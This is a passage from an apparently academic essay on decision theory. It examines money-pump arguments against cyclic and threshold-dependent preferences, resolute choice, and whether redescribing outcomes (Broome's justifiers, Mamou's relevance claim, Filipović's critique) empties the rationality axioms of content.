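At the last offer, he would take the assistant professorship. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and he would take associate. At the start, then, he is choosing between an associate professorship and a full professorship minus $20. He prefers the latter, so he pays for a post he already had, even though he has foreseen everything.

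Foresight therefore does not save cyclic preferences. For the threshold agent, the result depends on what its preferences are about. An agent with end-point preferences has no cycle, and foresight is all it needs. Another agent might care only about final sums of money and judge them by whatever threshold it has at the time. If it looks ahead, it too refuses the first swap, because it knows it would then trade the 59 for L minus 2.

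The agent has avoided a sure loss, but it settles for 0.560 because it can't trust itself to keep the 59. Taking the 59 and keeping it would have scored 1.059 by its present threshold.

The trader can take advantage of this. Suppose the agent already has S, a guaranteed 60, and its threshold is 50 today but will rise to 100 tomorrow. Tomorrow, the trader will offer to exchange L for the agent's S, for a fee of 1. Today, the trader offers to stay away tomorrow for a fee of 5.

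The agent knows that it would accept tomorrow's swap, since L minus 1 will then be worth 0.559 and S only 0.060. By today's threshold, L minus 1 is also worth 0.559, but a certain 55 is worth 1.055, so the agent pays the 5 and would have paid as much as 10. It has knowingly paid for something it could have had for free, since it could have kept the whole 60 by turning down both offers.

With end-point preferences, the agent would not pay 5 to keep the trader away. Paying would leave it with 55 and a threshold of 100, which it values at 0.055, while it values letting the trader come at 0.559. It wants tomorrow's offer because it already ranks outcomes as it will rank them tomorrow.

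### Resolve and memory

An agent could also try to get the 1.059 through resolute choice, an idea developed by the philosopher Edward McClennen. A resolute agent keeps to its plan even if it would have chosen differently without one. The threshold agent would plan to accept S and keep it, and would then refuse L after its threshold rose.

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* quotes McClennen's description of resolute choice as a cooperative arrangement between a person's present and future selves, and questions whether it is psychologically feasible. Here the arrangement would be rather one-sided, because the plan is worth 1.059 by the agent's threshold when it adopts the plan, but only 0.059 by its threshold when it has to carry the plan out.

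Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. In the simplest version, the agent sticks to its plan even though it now prefers to abandon it. He considers this irrational because the preference already reflects everything the agent cares about.

In two other versions, adopting the plan either changes the agent's preferences or makes it unable to deviate, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Gustafsson objects that the original problem did not include the option of adopting such a plan. Even if we add that option, we can make its cost high enough that the agent would not choose it. In a weaker version, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. That can't help the threshold agent, which strongly prefers L once its threshold is 100.

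The remaining two versions rely on a preference for being steadfast. In one, the preference is second-order and separate from the agent's ordinary preferences. Gustafsson replies that if the agent cares about steadfastness, its ordinary preferences should already include it. In the other version, the ordinary preferences do include it, and the final outcomes include whether the agent has kept to its plan.

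This last version is also a form of redescription. Gustafsson objects that merely having adopted a plan gives no reason to follow it once the reasons for adopting it no longer apply. He says the same about wanting, for its own sake, not to be the victim of a money pump. Once the agent can no longer keep its original holding for free, that loss is a sunk cost, and he thinks it is irrational to care about it. He acknowledges that this goes beyond purely formal decision theory, since it restricts what a rational agent may care about.

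Even if he is right, the objection doesn't affect the path agent. When the second offer arrives, the first period is over and its score can't change. The agent compares 0.059 for keeping the 59 with 0.558 for swapping, and it swaps. It accepted the first offer for a success that was still to come, so neither choice depends on a sunk cost or requires resolve.

Another common objection is that money-pump arguments assume an agent without memory. They rely on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of an option depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Critics say a real agent could remember what it started with, recognise the scheme, and refuse the trade that would complete the cycle, even if it had to pass up an option it currently preferred.

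The principle allows the past to affect a rational choice, but only by affecting the options that remain. Gustafsson discusses an example by Mark Machina in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Once Abigail wins the toss, the mother prefers to give her the treat. This preference seems to depend on an option that is no longer available, Benjamin's winning the toss. Gustafsson's explanation is that she cares about fairness, and that giving Abigail the treat fairly is a different outcome from giving it to her unfairly. The mother needs to remember the toss to know which of these outcomes she can still bring about.

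This is a good answer to the charge that the argument ignores the past. Critics can still say that a particular agent cares about its past, but they have to defend that claim as an account of the agent's values. Someone who thinks it reasonable to care about keeping one's plans will reject Gustafsson's restriction on preferences and find his case against resolute choice less convincing.

Better memory would not help the threshold agent with the second offer. The threshold already reflects some memory, since it rose because the agent had secured 59. Even if the agent remembers that L was once free, it can now get L only by paying 2, and by its current standard L minus 2 is far better than 59. Memory would help if the threshold fell back to 50 and the trader returned, because an agent that remembered the first round could refuse to begin a second.

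Avoiding money pumps also does not prove that an agent's preferences are coherent. *On money pumps* (2001) shows that behaviour can be invulnerable to them even if it satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions. So an agent that avoids every loss through resolve or a good memory may still not be choosing according to a single ranking.

### One preference or a succession

The agent that paid the trader 5 to stay away might deny that it did anything wrong. A man may pay a lawyer to stop his heirs from selling the family house. If the agent's preferences tomorrow are as separate from its preferences today as the heirs' preferences are from the man's, it had a similar reason to pay. But if the agent has a single preference covering both days, the payment makes no sense.

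Dynamic consistency is one formal condition for telling these cases apart. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states it for preferences that may depend on the past. Suppose two plans begin with the same consumption today, and whatever happens next, the agent will like the rest of the first plan at least as well as the rest of the second, given the history it will have by then. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to like the whole first plan at least as well as the second today.

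Suppose the threshold agent compares two plans that both begin by swapping L for 59. In the first plan it keeps the 59, and in the second it then swaps the 59 for L minus 2. Once its threshold is 100, it will prefer to make the second swap. But if it judges money by its present threshold, it now prefers the plan of keeping the 59, by 1.059 to 0.558, so it violates the condition.

An agent with end-point preferences satisfies this condition here, because today it already values swapping at 0.558 and keeping the 59 at 0.059. The path agent also satisfies it, valuing the two plans at 1.558 and 1.059. Each agent has a moving threshold but a single preference over histories, because it allows for tomorrow's threshold when it ranks the plans today.

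The myopic agent might try to excuse its loss by claiming to be a succession of selves with different preferences. Brian Hedden defends the victims of money pumps by comparing them to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who each act rationally but reach a result that both like less than one they could have reached together. Gustafsson answers that the dilemma arises only because the players have different preferences, whereas the agent's preferences in his money pumps stay the same throughout.

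That answer does not work against a succession of threshold selves, because their preferences do differ. The self with a threshold of 50 prefers a certain 59 to L, and the self with a threshold of 100 prefers L. Hedden's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma still fails here, because the earlier self can secure the better result alone, which neither player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can do. Both selves prefer L to L minus 2, and the earlier self can make sure of L by turning down the first swap. So even on this view, the earlier self makes a mistake by its own standard if it knows what the later self will do.

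Preferences that change over time need not lead to such losses. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, studies people whose preferences depend on what they have been consuming. He calls their preferences adaptive if, whenever they prefer something to what they are used to, they still prefer it after getting used to it. Someone with adaptive preferences who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. The threshold agent's preferences are not adaptive in this sense, because it prefers 59 to L only until it has the 59.

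Von Weizsäcker then considers a series of changes, each an improvement by the preferences the person has at the time. He proves that, under some further conditions on preferences over bundles of goods, such a series can't return to its starting point if the preferences are adaptive. According to the summary of *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), he also proves a converse, that preferences must be adaptive if no series of improvements goes in a circle. In that case, a fixed function ranks bundles by which of them the person can reach from which others through improvements, even though her preferences change.

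The further conditions matter because preferences can be adaptive and still cycle. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with three options, in which someone used to A prefers B, someone used to B prefers C, and someone used to C prefers A. Her preferences are adaptive because, once she is used to each new option, she still prefers it to the previous one. Yet three moves bring her back to A, so being content with each change doesn't guarantee that the whole series is worth paying for.

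Von Weizsäcker assumes that people welcome a series of improvements even though they know their preferences will change, as long as they don't expect to end up where they began. He contrasts this with theories in which people have preferences about which preferences to have. He says such theories bring back the fixed preferences he wants to do without, because the higher-order preferences never change.

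The function u(x, a) restores a fixed preference in much the same way, since its ranking of outcomes stays the same when the threshold moves. This helps someone defending the threshold agent, because such a ranking would make the agent's preferences coherent. But the defender has to show that the agent really has this ranking, and there is little reason to think so if the agent judges every offer only by its threshold at the time.

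## Does redescription make the axioms empty?

The defender of the threshold agent wants to count 59 with a threshold of 50 and 59 with a threshold of 100 as different outcomes. But if she may divide outcomes whenever a preference looks inconsistent, no preference will ever be inconsistent. John Broome raised this problem for redescription in general in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and returned to it in *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993).

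### Maurice, a polite guest and Herb

Broome's example is a man called Maurice, whose options are visiting Rome, going mountaineering and staying at home. He chooses home over Rome because cities bore him, and Rome over the mountains because mountaineering frightens him. But he chooses the mountains over home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't strike him as cowardly, since visiting Rome is a cultured thing to do.

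Maurice's preferences form a cycle, yet his explanation makes sense. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out that such cases are easy to construct. They need only two considerations, such as boredom and cowardice, that conflict in some pairs of options but not in others.

The usual way to save transitivity is to split "home" into two outcomes, staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one. Maurice then has a consistent order, from best to worst: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice.

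*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which splitting one outcome into two seems clearly right. A guest may choose one of two pieces of fruit, and the host will eat the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered a big apple and a small one, he politely takes the small one. If the outcomes are only the pieces of fruit he eats, his preferences are cyclic. But taking the big apple leaves the host with an orange in the first case and a small apple in the last. A guest who cares at all about his host has reason to treat these as different outcomes, and we don't have to invent a new feature to tell them apart.

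Filipović contrasts Maurice with an investor called Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb chooses between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen. He likes the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault, but he hates the idea of buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, or Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. He therefore prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Few people would call this rational, but we can treat Herb as we treated Maurice. If we split Fiat into two options, his order from best to worst becomes Fiat when the alternative is Renault, Renault, Volkswagen, and Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen.

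The same method works for any choices between pairs of options. We replace each option x with several outcomes of the form "x when the alternative was y", one for each possible y, so three options become six outcomes. Each outcome appears in only one of the agent's choices. A cycle needs outcomes that appear in at least two, so the agent's choices can't form a cycle. We can also define a utility function by assigning 1 to every outcome the agent chose and 0 to every outcome it rejected. We did much the same with whole histories in the policy description of the threshold agent, and people make a similar claim about the policies of AI systems.

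The other axioms have the same problem. Filipović notes that Broome raises it for independence and the philosopher James Dreier for continuity. In the earlier example, a person takes $1 million for sure over an even chance of $3 million, but takes a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million. We can distinguish getting nothing from getting nothing after turning down a sure million, and give them utilities of 0 and −1. If $1 million is worth 1 and $3 million is worth 2.2, the sure million beats the even chance by 1 to 0.6, and the one-in-three chance wins the other comparison by about 0.73 to 0.67. Both choices now maximise expected utility. Distinguishing the two outcomes is reasonable if the person would bitterly regret having turned down the million, but the same utilities would fit her choices even if she wouldn't.

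Labelling every outcome with its alternatives creates a problem when we try to derive utilities from preferences. The theorem we use for this needs a large domain of prospects, in which the same outcome can be a prize in many different lotteries. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, points out that we can't put an outcome into these other lotteries if it can exist only in one choice situation. For example, "Fiat when the only alternative is Renault" can't be a prize in a gamble that Herb compares with Volkswagen. We can still write down our 1s and 0s, but we can no longer use the theorem to derive them from Herb's preferences. Wedgwood considers this fatal for anyone who thinks utility is merely a way of describing a ranking.

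Pairs of money and threshold are better in this respect. The same threshold can accompany many different offers, so an agent whose choices formed a cycle while its threshold stayed at 50 would still violate transitivity. A cycle is consistent with the function u(x, a) only if the threshold moves. This restricts the agent's choices as long as we know the rule that moves the threshold. Without such a rule, we could pick a threshold to suit each choice after seeing it, and Freeman's result about free reference points shows that this would fit any behaviour.

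### Broome's two remedies

Broome used the problem against a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. Hume wrote that a man who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason. A moderate Humean agrees that no preference is irrational by itself, but holds that several preferences together can be inconsistent. An extreme Humean thinks that rationality permits any pattern of preferences whatsoever. In Mamou's reconstruction, Broome argues against the moderate view roughly as follows:

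1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice seems to have rational preferences that are not transitive. To keep transitivity, we have to split one of his outcomes.
3. If we may split outcomes without restriction, every pattern of preferences becomes transitive, and transitivity forbids nothing.
4. We can restrict splitting either by denying that certain outcomes are different or by requiring people to be indifferent between them.
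5. A moderate Humean can't accept either restriction.
6. So she must become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

Broome calls the first restriction the principle of individuation by justifiers. Under this principle, two outcomes are distinct exactly when there is a justifier between them, meaning a difference that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If there is no justifier between the two Fiat outcomes, they are the same outcome, and Herb's original cycle comes back.

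The alternative is a rational requirement of indifference. It allows us to divide outcomes as finely as we like, but requires people to be indifferent between two outcomes unless they differ in a justifier. Herb then faces two Fiat outcomes that he must rank equally. He is irrational because he ranks one at the top and the other at the bottom. According to Filipović, Broome regards the two remedies as essentially the same condition.

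Maurice's case depends on whether staying at home really would be cowardly. If it would, he has a justifier, because cowardice makes the outcome worse. Broome's theory is ultimately about how good outcomes are, and a justifier has to be able to affect how good an outcome is. In the preface to *Weighing Goods*, Broome says that a person's preferences may or may not determine what is good for her, so he can say that Herb's preference for one Fiat outcome over the other doesn't make it any better. Filipović also cites a passage in which Broome refuses to split an outcome because comparing it with various alternatives only brings different considerations to mind, without changing how good the outcome is.

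A Humean can't accept this. Suppose Herb prefers a Fiat when the alternative is a Renault to a Fiat when the alternative is a Volkswagen, and has no other preferences. He can't be inconsistent, because this preference has nothing to conflict with. Yet both remedies rule it out, one because it implies that he prefers an outcome to itself and the other because it requires him to be indifferent. A Humean who rejects both remedies has to accept that any pattern of preferences among the options people actually face is rationally permissible. Dreier replies that transitivity still constrains preferences that nobody could act on.

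Wedgwood also thinks that decision theory needs facts about goodness, but he argues for this by asking what kind of mental state a preference is. Likings often conflict, even in a rational person, so they won't satisfy the axioms. Choices won't either, because they depend too much on what else is available. A person might consider a career in the army and a career in the church equally eligible, without thinking them equally good. If she is then offered a second army career, like the first but paying $500 more, she will rule out the first and keep the church as an option. Judged by her choices, she now prefers the church to the first army career, although she had no such preference when those were her only options.

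Preferences would satisfy the axioms if preferring A to B simply meant having a higher expectation of A's goodness. But then, Wedgwood says, a rational person's expectations of goodness would guide her choices, and we could leave out utility. On this view, the defender of the threshold agent has to show that having 59 is worse when the threshold is 100, not just that the agent then gives it up.

### Can the Humean restrict redescription?

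A moderate Humean needs a restriction that comes from the agent's own concerns. One source is Philip Pettit's 1991 argument that people desire prospects because of their properties. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but going would disappoint his mother. He both wants to go and wants not to, and this makes sense because the same evening has one property he likes and another he doesn't. Decision theory starts with attitudes to outcomes and lets us individuate the outcomes in any way, so Pettit concluded that we have to work out which properties matter from our everyday understanding of why people want things.

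Pettit's view suggests the test that a property justifies splitting an outcome if it also bears on the agent's other choices. Maurice's dislike of cowardice should also affect, for example, whether he speaks up at a meeting. The property "being Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" can only turn up in one of Herb's choices, so we learn nothing from it about the others. But this test is too lenient. Filipović imagines that Herb expects Italian shares to do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. Herb could apply this idea to any number of companies, so it passes the test, but it would still be a silly reason for splitting an outcome.

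Mamou finds Pettit's appeal to everyday psychology unconvincing, and Filipović doubts that it suits a normative theory, since Pettit himself concluded that decision theory is neither autonomous nor practical. But the appeal is still useful for checking a proposed description against an agent's other choices. For example, if the threshold agent cares about meeting its threshold, it should be willing to pay to prevent the threshold from rising when nothing else is at stake.

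Mamou's own reply to Broome is that decision theory was never meant to restrict redescription. A textbook problem that lists only the payments for bets on the colour of a ball assumes that we take no pleasure in the colour itself. If we did, the colour would belong in the outcomes. In general, the theory assumes that the description of a decision already includes everything relevant that the agent cares about. Mamou calls this the relevance claim.

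Maurice can say that his decision has three outcomes, or that it has four because cowardice matters to him, but he can't say that both descriptions capture everything he cares about. His preferences are irrational if the three-outcome description is right, but not if the four-outcome one is. Decision theory doesn't determine which description is right. Mamou therefore thinks that Broome has made a category mistake, and that a separate theory of representation should deal with the choice of description.

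Mamou defends the separation with an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. People usually prefer a programme that will save 200 to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when they hear that 400 people will die under the first programme, and that under the second there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will die, they usually prefer the second. To call them inconsistent, we have to assume that they care only about how many people live or die, and that "saved" and "not dead" mean the same to them. Mamou argues that if one theory judged both the description and the choice, we could not tell which was wrong.

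He also considers whether Richard Jeffrey's decision theory would remove the problem. In Jeffrey's theory, agents rank propositions, and the value of an unspecific proposition is the probability-weighted average of the values of the more specific ones it covers. For the threshold agent, "I have 59" would then be an acceptable description that leaves out the threshold. If thresholds of 50 and 100 were equally likely given that it has 59, the proposition would be worth 0.559, halfway between 1.059 and 0.059. The two levels of description are consistent, but we still don't know which one the agent used when it chose. Mamou says the same about Maurice.

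Filipović replies that the relevance claim does not exclude Herb, because Herb cares a great deal whether Fiat is offered alongside Renault or Volkswagen. A description that includes everything he cares about will therefore have four outcomes. This objection is in some tension with Filipović's own example, which stipulates that Herb's only objective is a higher return. On that stipulation, Herb does not care about the alternatives themselves, so the relevant description contains only returns and he is inconsistent by his own standard. Filipović can drop the stipulation, though, and an investor who does care about such comparisons will pass Mamou's test.

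Mamou admits that a Humean might still face Broome's argument when she works out which descriptions are acceptable. His reply protects decision theory but leaves open whether Herb is rational. Still, the relevance claim requires the threshold agent's defender to commit to one description and use it for every choice. She can't assess the first swap by money and the present threshold, then include the later threshold only when someone points out the loss.

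Filipović also mentions a 2020 article in which Roberto Fumagalli answers the charge that redescription makes decision theory trivial. Filipović sees little difference, for normative theory, between Fumagalli's answers and those of Broome and Mamou. If that is right, Fumagalli also has to choose between relying on the agent's concerns and bringing in an outside standard.

### Too permissive or unjustified?

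Filipović thinks that every restriction on redescription will have one of two faults. A restriction that depends on the agent's own concerns will be too permissive, because those concerns determine both what the agent's outcomes are and how it ranks them. If an agent ranks A in a way that seems inconsistent, it usually has some reason for doing so. We can use that reason to split A into two outcomes, which removes the inconsistency.

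If we instead let an outside standard overrule the agent, we need a normative theory to supply the standard, and rationality then requires more than consistency. Broome would not see this as a fault, because he argued for it. Filipović's more serious complaint is that Broome can't say which facts are justifiers without circular reasoning.

To show this, Filipović changes Maurice's reasons. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after turning down a real one. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, we need to know whether it makes the outcome worse. But Filipović thinks we can only find that out by deciding whether Maurice may rationally treat the outcome as different. If silliness counts, he asks, why doesn't Herb's hatred of certain comparisons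 count as well? Broome would need a list of permissible feelings. If silliness doesn't count, it is hard to see why Maurice should care about being rational, since he would have to give up something he values more.

The circularity arises in cases like this one, but it need not arise in every case. We can know that cowardice is a fault, or that a host would like the bigger apple, without knowing how someone ranks holidays or fruit. As long as some differences clearly fail to be justifiers, transitivity rules out some patterns of preference. A standard with unclear borderline cases can still exclude Herb, but it won't settle every dispute about thresholds, and anyone who uses it has to defend a claim about what is good.

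Filipović further objects that the facts that serve as justifiers vary from place to place. What people regard as cowardly, for example, depends on their culture. Two people could then have the same preferences for the same reasons, but only one of them would be rational. He also thinks transitivity becomes less obviously true once we restrict it to correct descriptions. "Preferences should be transitive" sounds like a basic principle, but "preferences should be transitive when we have described the outcomes correctly" is a weaker and less intuitive claim.

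Filipović argues that money-pump arguments support the axioms only if outcomes are things people can trade. For example, Maurice pays to exchange mountaineering for Rome, then pays again to exchange Rome for home. When someone offers him mountaineering once more, refusing would be cowardly, so he pays a third time and is back where he started. He has lost money even though his preferences over the four outcomes are transitive.

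Broome thinks this is a trick. Maurice had paid for home without cowardice, and the new offer turned it into home with cowardice. It is as if someone had stolen his shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader has no unfair advantage, because he knows nothing that Maurice doesn't. If the axioms are supposed to protect people from exploitation, they should prevent this kind of trade.

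The threshold agent can't use Broome's excuse, whoever is right about Maurice. The mere offer of mountaineering spoils Maurice's stay at home, but the agent's threshold rises only because it accepts the first swap and secures 59. If it had refused, it would still have L and a threshold of 50. So even with a genuine justifier, an agent that understands its own rule has less excuse for the loss than Maurice does.

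Filipović would divide outcomes less finely. An outcome should be something that a person can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of the alternatives. Staying at home is then a single outcome, however Maurice feels about what he turned down. This makes Maurice's preferences intransitive, but Filipović thinks they can still be rational, because rationality requires transitivity only in some domains.

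Filipović suggests using the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's work to say which rules are rational in which domains. Gigerenzer judges a rule by how accurate, frugal and efficient it is in a given environment. If Maurice finds all three options acceptable, he could take the first one he is offered, and he would never go round in a circle despite his preferences. Filipović also cites Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, who reviewed over 100 studies and found no evidence that people who violated the axioms were being money-pumped.

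His suggestion that satisficing protects people from money pumps depends on the threshold staying fixed. Maurice stops because his first option remains acceptable after he takes it. The agent in the running example also takes the first acceptable offer, but once its threshold rises, 59 is no longer acceptable and it starts trading again. Its preferences also lack the feature of Maurice's that Filipović thinks excuses intransitivity. Maurice applies different considerations to different pairs of options, whereas the agent applies one formula to every option it has at a given time, and that formula changes only when the threshold does.

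Under Filipović's proposal, we would judge the agent's rule by its results. It might do well in a world where success is a sign of better offers to come, but it loses 2 to the trader. This seems a sensible way to assess a rule for choosing, but it gives up the defence that redescription was supposed to provide, that the agent has coherent preferences and not merely a rule that sometimes works.

### Three kinds of threshold

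Whether a threshold is a justifier depends on what else changes when the threshold changes. The three cases below are invented, so the authors' likely answers are inferred from their arguments. Fumagalli should agree with Broome and Mamou wherever they agree with each other, if his position is as close to theirs as Filipović thinks.

#### A person who feels let down

Suppose a woman is pleased with 59 when she hoped for 50, but disappointed with 59 when she hoped for 100. The threshold alone is not a justifier, since a person could set herself a target of 100, miss it and feel fine. Her disappointment is a better candidate because it is an unpleasant part of the outcome and makes it worse for her, even though she has the same amount of money.

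Broome should be able to accept this. In *The mutual determination of wants and benefits* (1994), he observed that how much a person wants something often affects how much pleasure it will bring her, and argued that decision theory can easily deal with this. But he would probably ask whether she is worse off or whether the threshold only makes her think about the larger sum. Filipović suspects, without being at all sure, that Broome would not count Maurice's feeling of silliness as a justifier. Disappointment that lasts after the decision seems a stronger case than a passing sense of having been inconsistent.

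Pettit treats disappointment as a property the agent has reason to dislike wherever it occurs, so we could look for signs of that dislike in her other choices. Mamou would include disappointment in the outcomes if the agent cares about it. Filipović would probably treat the agent's feelings as part of her reasons for valuing 59 as she does, not as part of the outcome, since she can't trade "59 and disappointed" with anybody.

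The disappointment doesn't have to be severe to explain her swaps. Each swap costs 1 and lowers her probability of missing her current threshold by 1/2, from 1/2 to 0 the first time and from 1 to 1/2 the second. If she judges each offer by her current threshold, as the myopic agent does, both swaps are worthwhile whenever disappointment is worse for her than losing 2.

Even so, the two swaps together do not reduce her chance of ending up disappointed, which is a half whether she keeps L or ends with L minus 2 and a threshold of 100. The swaps therefore make sense only if she enjoys having a secure 59 in the meantime enough to make up for the fees. Her disappointment gives her a reason to distinguish the outcomes, but defending the swaps also requires this further fact about her feelings.

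#### A threshold that records a promise

Suppose that two builders each receive 59 for the same job. The first builder's client had promised 50, and the second's had promised 100. The second builder has been short-changed by 41 and has a claim against her client, whether or not she feels bad about it. The broken promise looks like a clear justifier because it is a fact about what happened, and we can recognise that it makes the outcome worse without first asking how the builder ranks her options.

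Broome could therefore accept the split even if the builder never found out what she was owed. Under his principle, it would be rational for her to prefer one outcome to the other, but she wouldn't have to. Mamou would include the promise in the outcome if the builder cares about it, and Pettit could say that being cheated is a property she dislikes. Filipović could also accept the split, because he allows outcomes to include their history as long as that history doesn't depend on the alternatives. He uses Dreier's example that $100 stolen is different from $100 received as a gift.

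He would add that what counts as a binding promise depends on local laws and customs, so the same preference might be rational in one place and not in another. That seems harmless here, because the builders really would be in different situations, since only one would have a claim to the money.

The threshold must still represent a promise after it moves. If it rises to 100 because the client has made a new and better promise, the builder has a reason to regard 59 as inadequate. If it rises only because she has 59 in the bank, nobody owes her any more than before, and the new threshold is an ambition rather than an entitlement. Defending the threshold agent this way would require someone whose obligations to it increase each time it succeeds, as under a contract that raises the guaranteed payment after the first target is met.

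#### A bare setting in a controller

Finally, suppose a simple controller makes the trades. It stores a number and uses it to calculate the value of each offer. Once it is guaranteed a payment of at least 50, it raises the number from 50 to 100. Nobody feels disappointed when a payment falls below the number, nobody has promised anything, and no other part of the system uses the number.

Here the threshold is not a justifier, because having 59 while the controller stores 50 is no better or worse for anyone than having 59 while it stores 100. These are therefore the same outcome under Broome's principle of individuation, so the original cycle comes back and the controller violates transitivity. The requirement of indifference leads to the same conclusion, because u(59, 50) and u(59, 100) would have to be equal, but the redescription sets them at 1.059 and 0.059.

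The mistake in splitting them resembles one that Broome (1993) finds in welfare economics in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*. Economists sometimes treat a cause of a person's preferences as one of the things she has preferences about, for example in the theory of endogenous preferences, which deals with preferences that economic life shapes. The controller's stored number causes it to accept or reject offers, but this doesn't show that the number is one of the things it trades for.

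Pettit's appeal to everyday explanation would probably lead to the same conclusion. If someone asked why the controller gave up 59, we would mention its setting but have no reason to say it wanted to meet a standard. Mamou would first ask which description is relevant. If the owner uses the controller only to make money, the outcomes are sums of money and the controller's choices are inconsistent by the owner's standard.

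The controller's choices depend on the number, but that doesn't show that the controller itself cares about it. If an agent cared about everything that affects its choices, Herb would also care about the alternatives next to each share, and no pattern of choice would be inconsistent.

Filipović takes the outcomes to be sums of money because those are what the controller can exchange. He would not have to condemn every intransitive choice the controller makes, but he could judge its rule by how well it performs, and the rule performs badly against this trader.

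The conclusion would change if something else depended on the stored number. Suppose a payment below that number shuts down a factory. A payment of 59 then keeps the factory open when the number is 50 and closes it when the number is 100. That is a good reason to distinguish the two outcomes, but we should then describe them by whether the factory stays open, and we can leave out the stored number.

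## Preferences that choices can and cannot reveal

Even when there is a good reason to treat two payments of 59 as different outcomes, doing so creates a technical problem. An outcome such as "Fiat when the only alternative is Renault" can't be a prize in most of the lotteries that the theorems about utility require. Outcomes that include the past or the chances an agent faced raise a similar problem.

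### The prospects that the theorems need

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) states von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for any mixture of mutually exclusive outcomes. If 60 and a holiday in Rome are outcomes, then the agent has to rank even a prospect that gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of the holiday and 60 otherwise. The independence axiom relies on this freedom to mix outcomes, because it involves mixing the same third prospect into any two others.

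Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem does not take probabilities as given. In his theory, an option assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the agent must rank every possible assignment. Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption. These assignments include constant acts, which lead to the same outcome in every state. Filipović remarks that people can rarely choose a constant act outside artificial examples.

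Sums of money meet the requirements of both theorems, since a trader can pay 60 with any probability, on heads, on tails or on both. But "nothing, and disappointed that the coin fell tails" can't happen if the coin falls heads, so it can't be assigned to that state, as Savage's theorem requires. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) explains that Savage's theory also requires the utility of an outcome not to depend on the state in which it occurs, so the outcome's description has to include everything that matters to the agent. Adding detail helps to meet this requirement but makes it harder to assign outcomes freely to states.

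The path description of the threshold agent has the same problem if it lists everything the agent held, because a holding can be a gamble. One such outcome is "60, held as a certainty throughout". Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires a prospect that gives this outcome with probability one half and nothing otherwise. But an agent with that prospect might get nothing, so even if it gets 60, it did not hold the 60 as a certainty throughout.

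Other histories can't be guaranteed. For example, the agent's round trip may produce the history "held a sure 59, then held the gamble L minus 2, and received 118". The theorem requires a prospect that guarantees this history, but if the 118 were guaranteed, the agent would have held a sure sum in the second period, not a gamble.

A trader could toss a coin before the first period and give the agent a guaranteed 60 if it lands heads. This solves the first problem if the history begins after the toss. But if the history includes the toss, a 60 that the agent had a 50% chance of missing is still a different outcome from a 60 that was certain all along.

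The defender can avoid most of these difficulties by describing paths in less detail. The scores used earlier depend only on whether the agent met its threshold in each period and on its final sum of money. A trader can guarantee "met, met, 118" by giving the agent a sure 118 at the start, which meets the thresholds of 50 and then 100. He can also offer "met, met, 118" as a lottery prize, as long as he draws the winner before the first period. The round trip is still worth 1.558. So the defender can keep these prospects if the agent values meeting its threshold, but not if it values the certainty of meeting it.

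An agent can still have a utility function when some prospects are impossible, but the function is harder to measure. To measure how much someone values a sure 60, we would normally vary the probability of 120 in a gamble between 120 and 0 until she likes the gamble as much as the 60. If outcomes include the chances she faced, each change in the probability also changes both prizes, so we have no fixed scale on which to measure the 60.

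### Preferences that nobody can act on

A preference is practical if some choice could express it and non-practical if none could. Maurice's preference for Rome over mountaineering is practical. But any preference he has between mountaineering and staying at home without being cowardly is non-practical, because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is an option.

Dreier proposed in 1996 that such non-practical preferences can show whether a redescription is genuine. As Filipović explains it, Maurice can imagine removing the cowardice and ask whether he would then rather stay at home than go to the mountains. Under the redescription, he ranks home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to say yes. If he says no, his preferences are still intransitive. Redescription therefore doesn't make transitivity empty, even though no actual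 choice could reveal the violation.

Dreier also asks whether Maurice cares about how his choice relates to the particular alternative. He considers Maurice irrational if Maurice hadn't noticed that his choices form a cycle, or noticed but didn't care. Dreier thinks the answer matters in practice because whether an action is rational depends on the preferences behind it, and whether those are rational depends on the agent's other preferences. Savage's theorem provides a precedent, since its constant acts already require preferences that people can seldom act on.

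Mamou argues that Dreier's test is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she would feel homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home, so she chooses home over Rome. Her choices seem reasonable, yet nothing suggests that she would prefer "home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering, as the test requires of Maurice.

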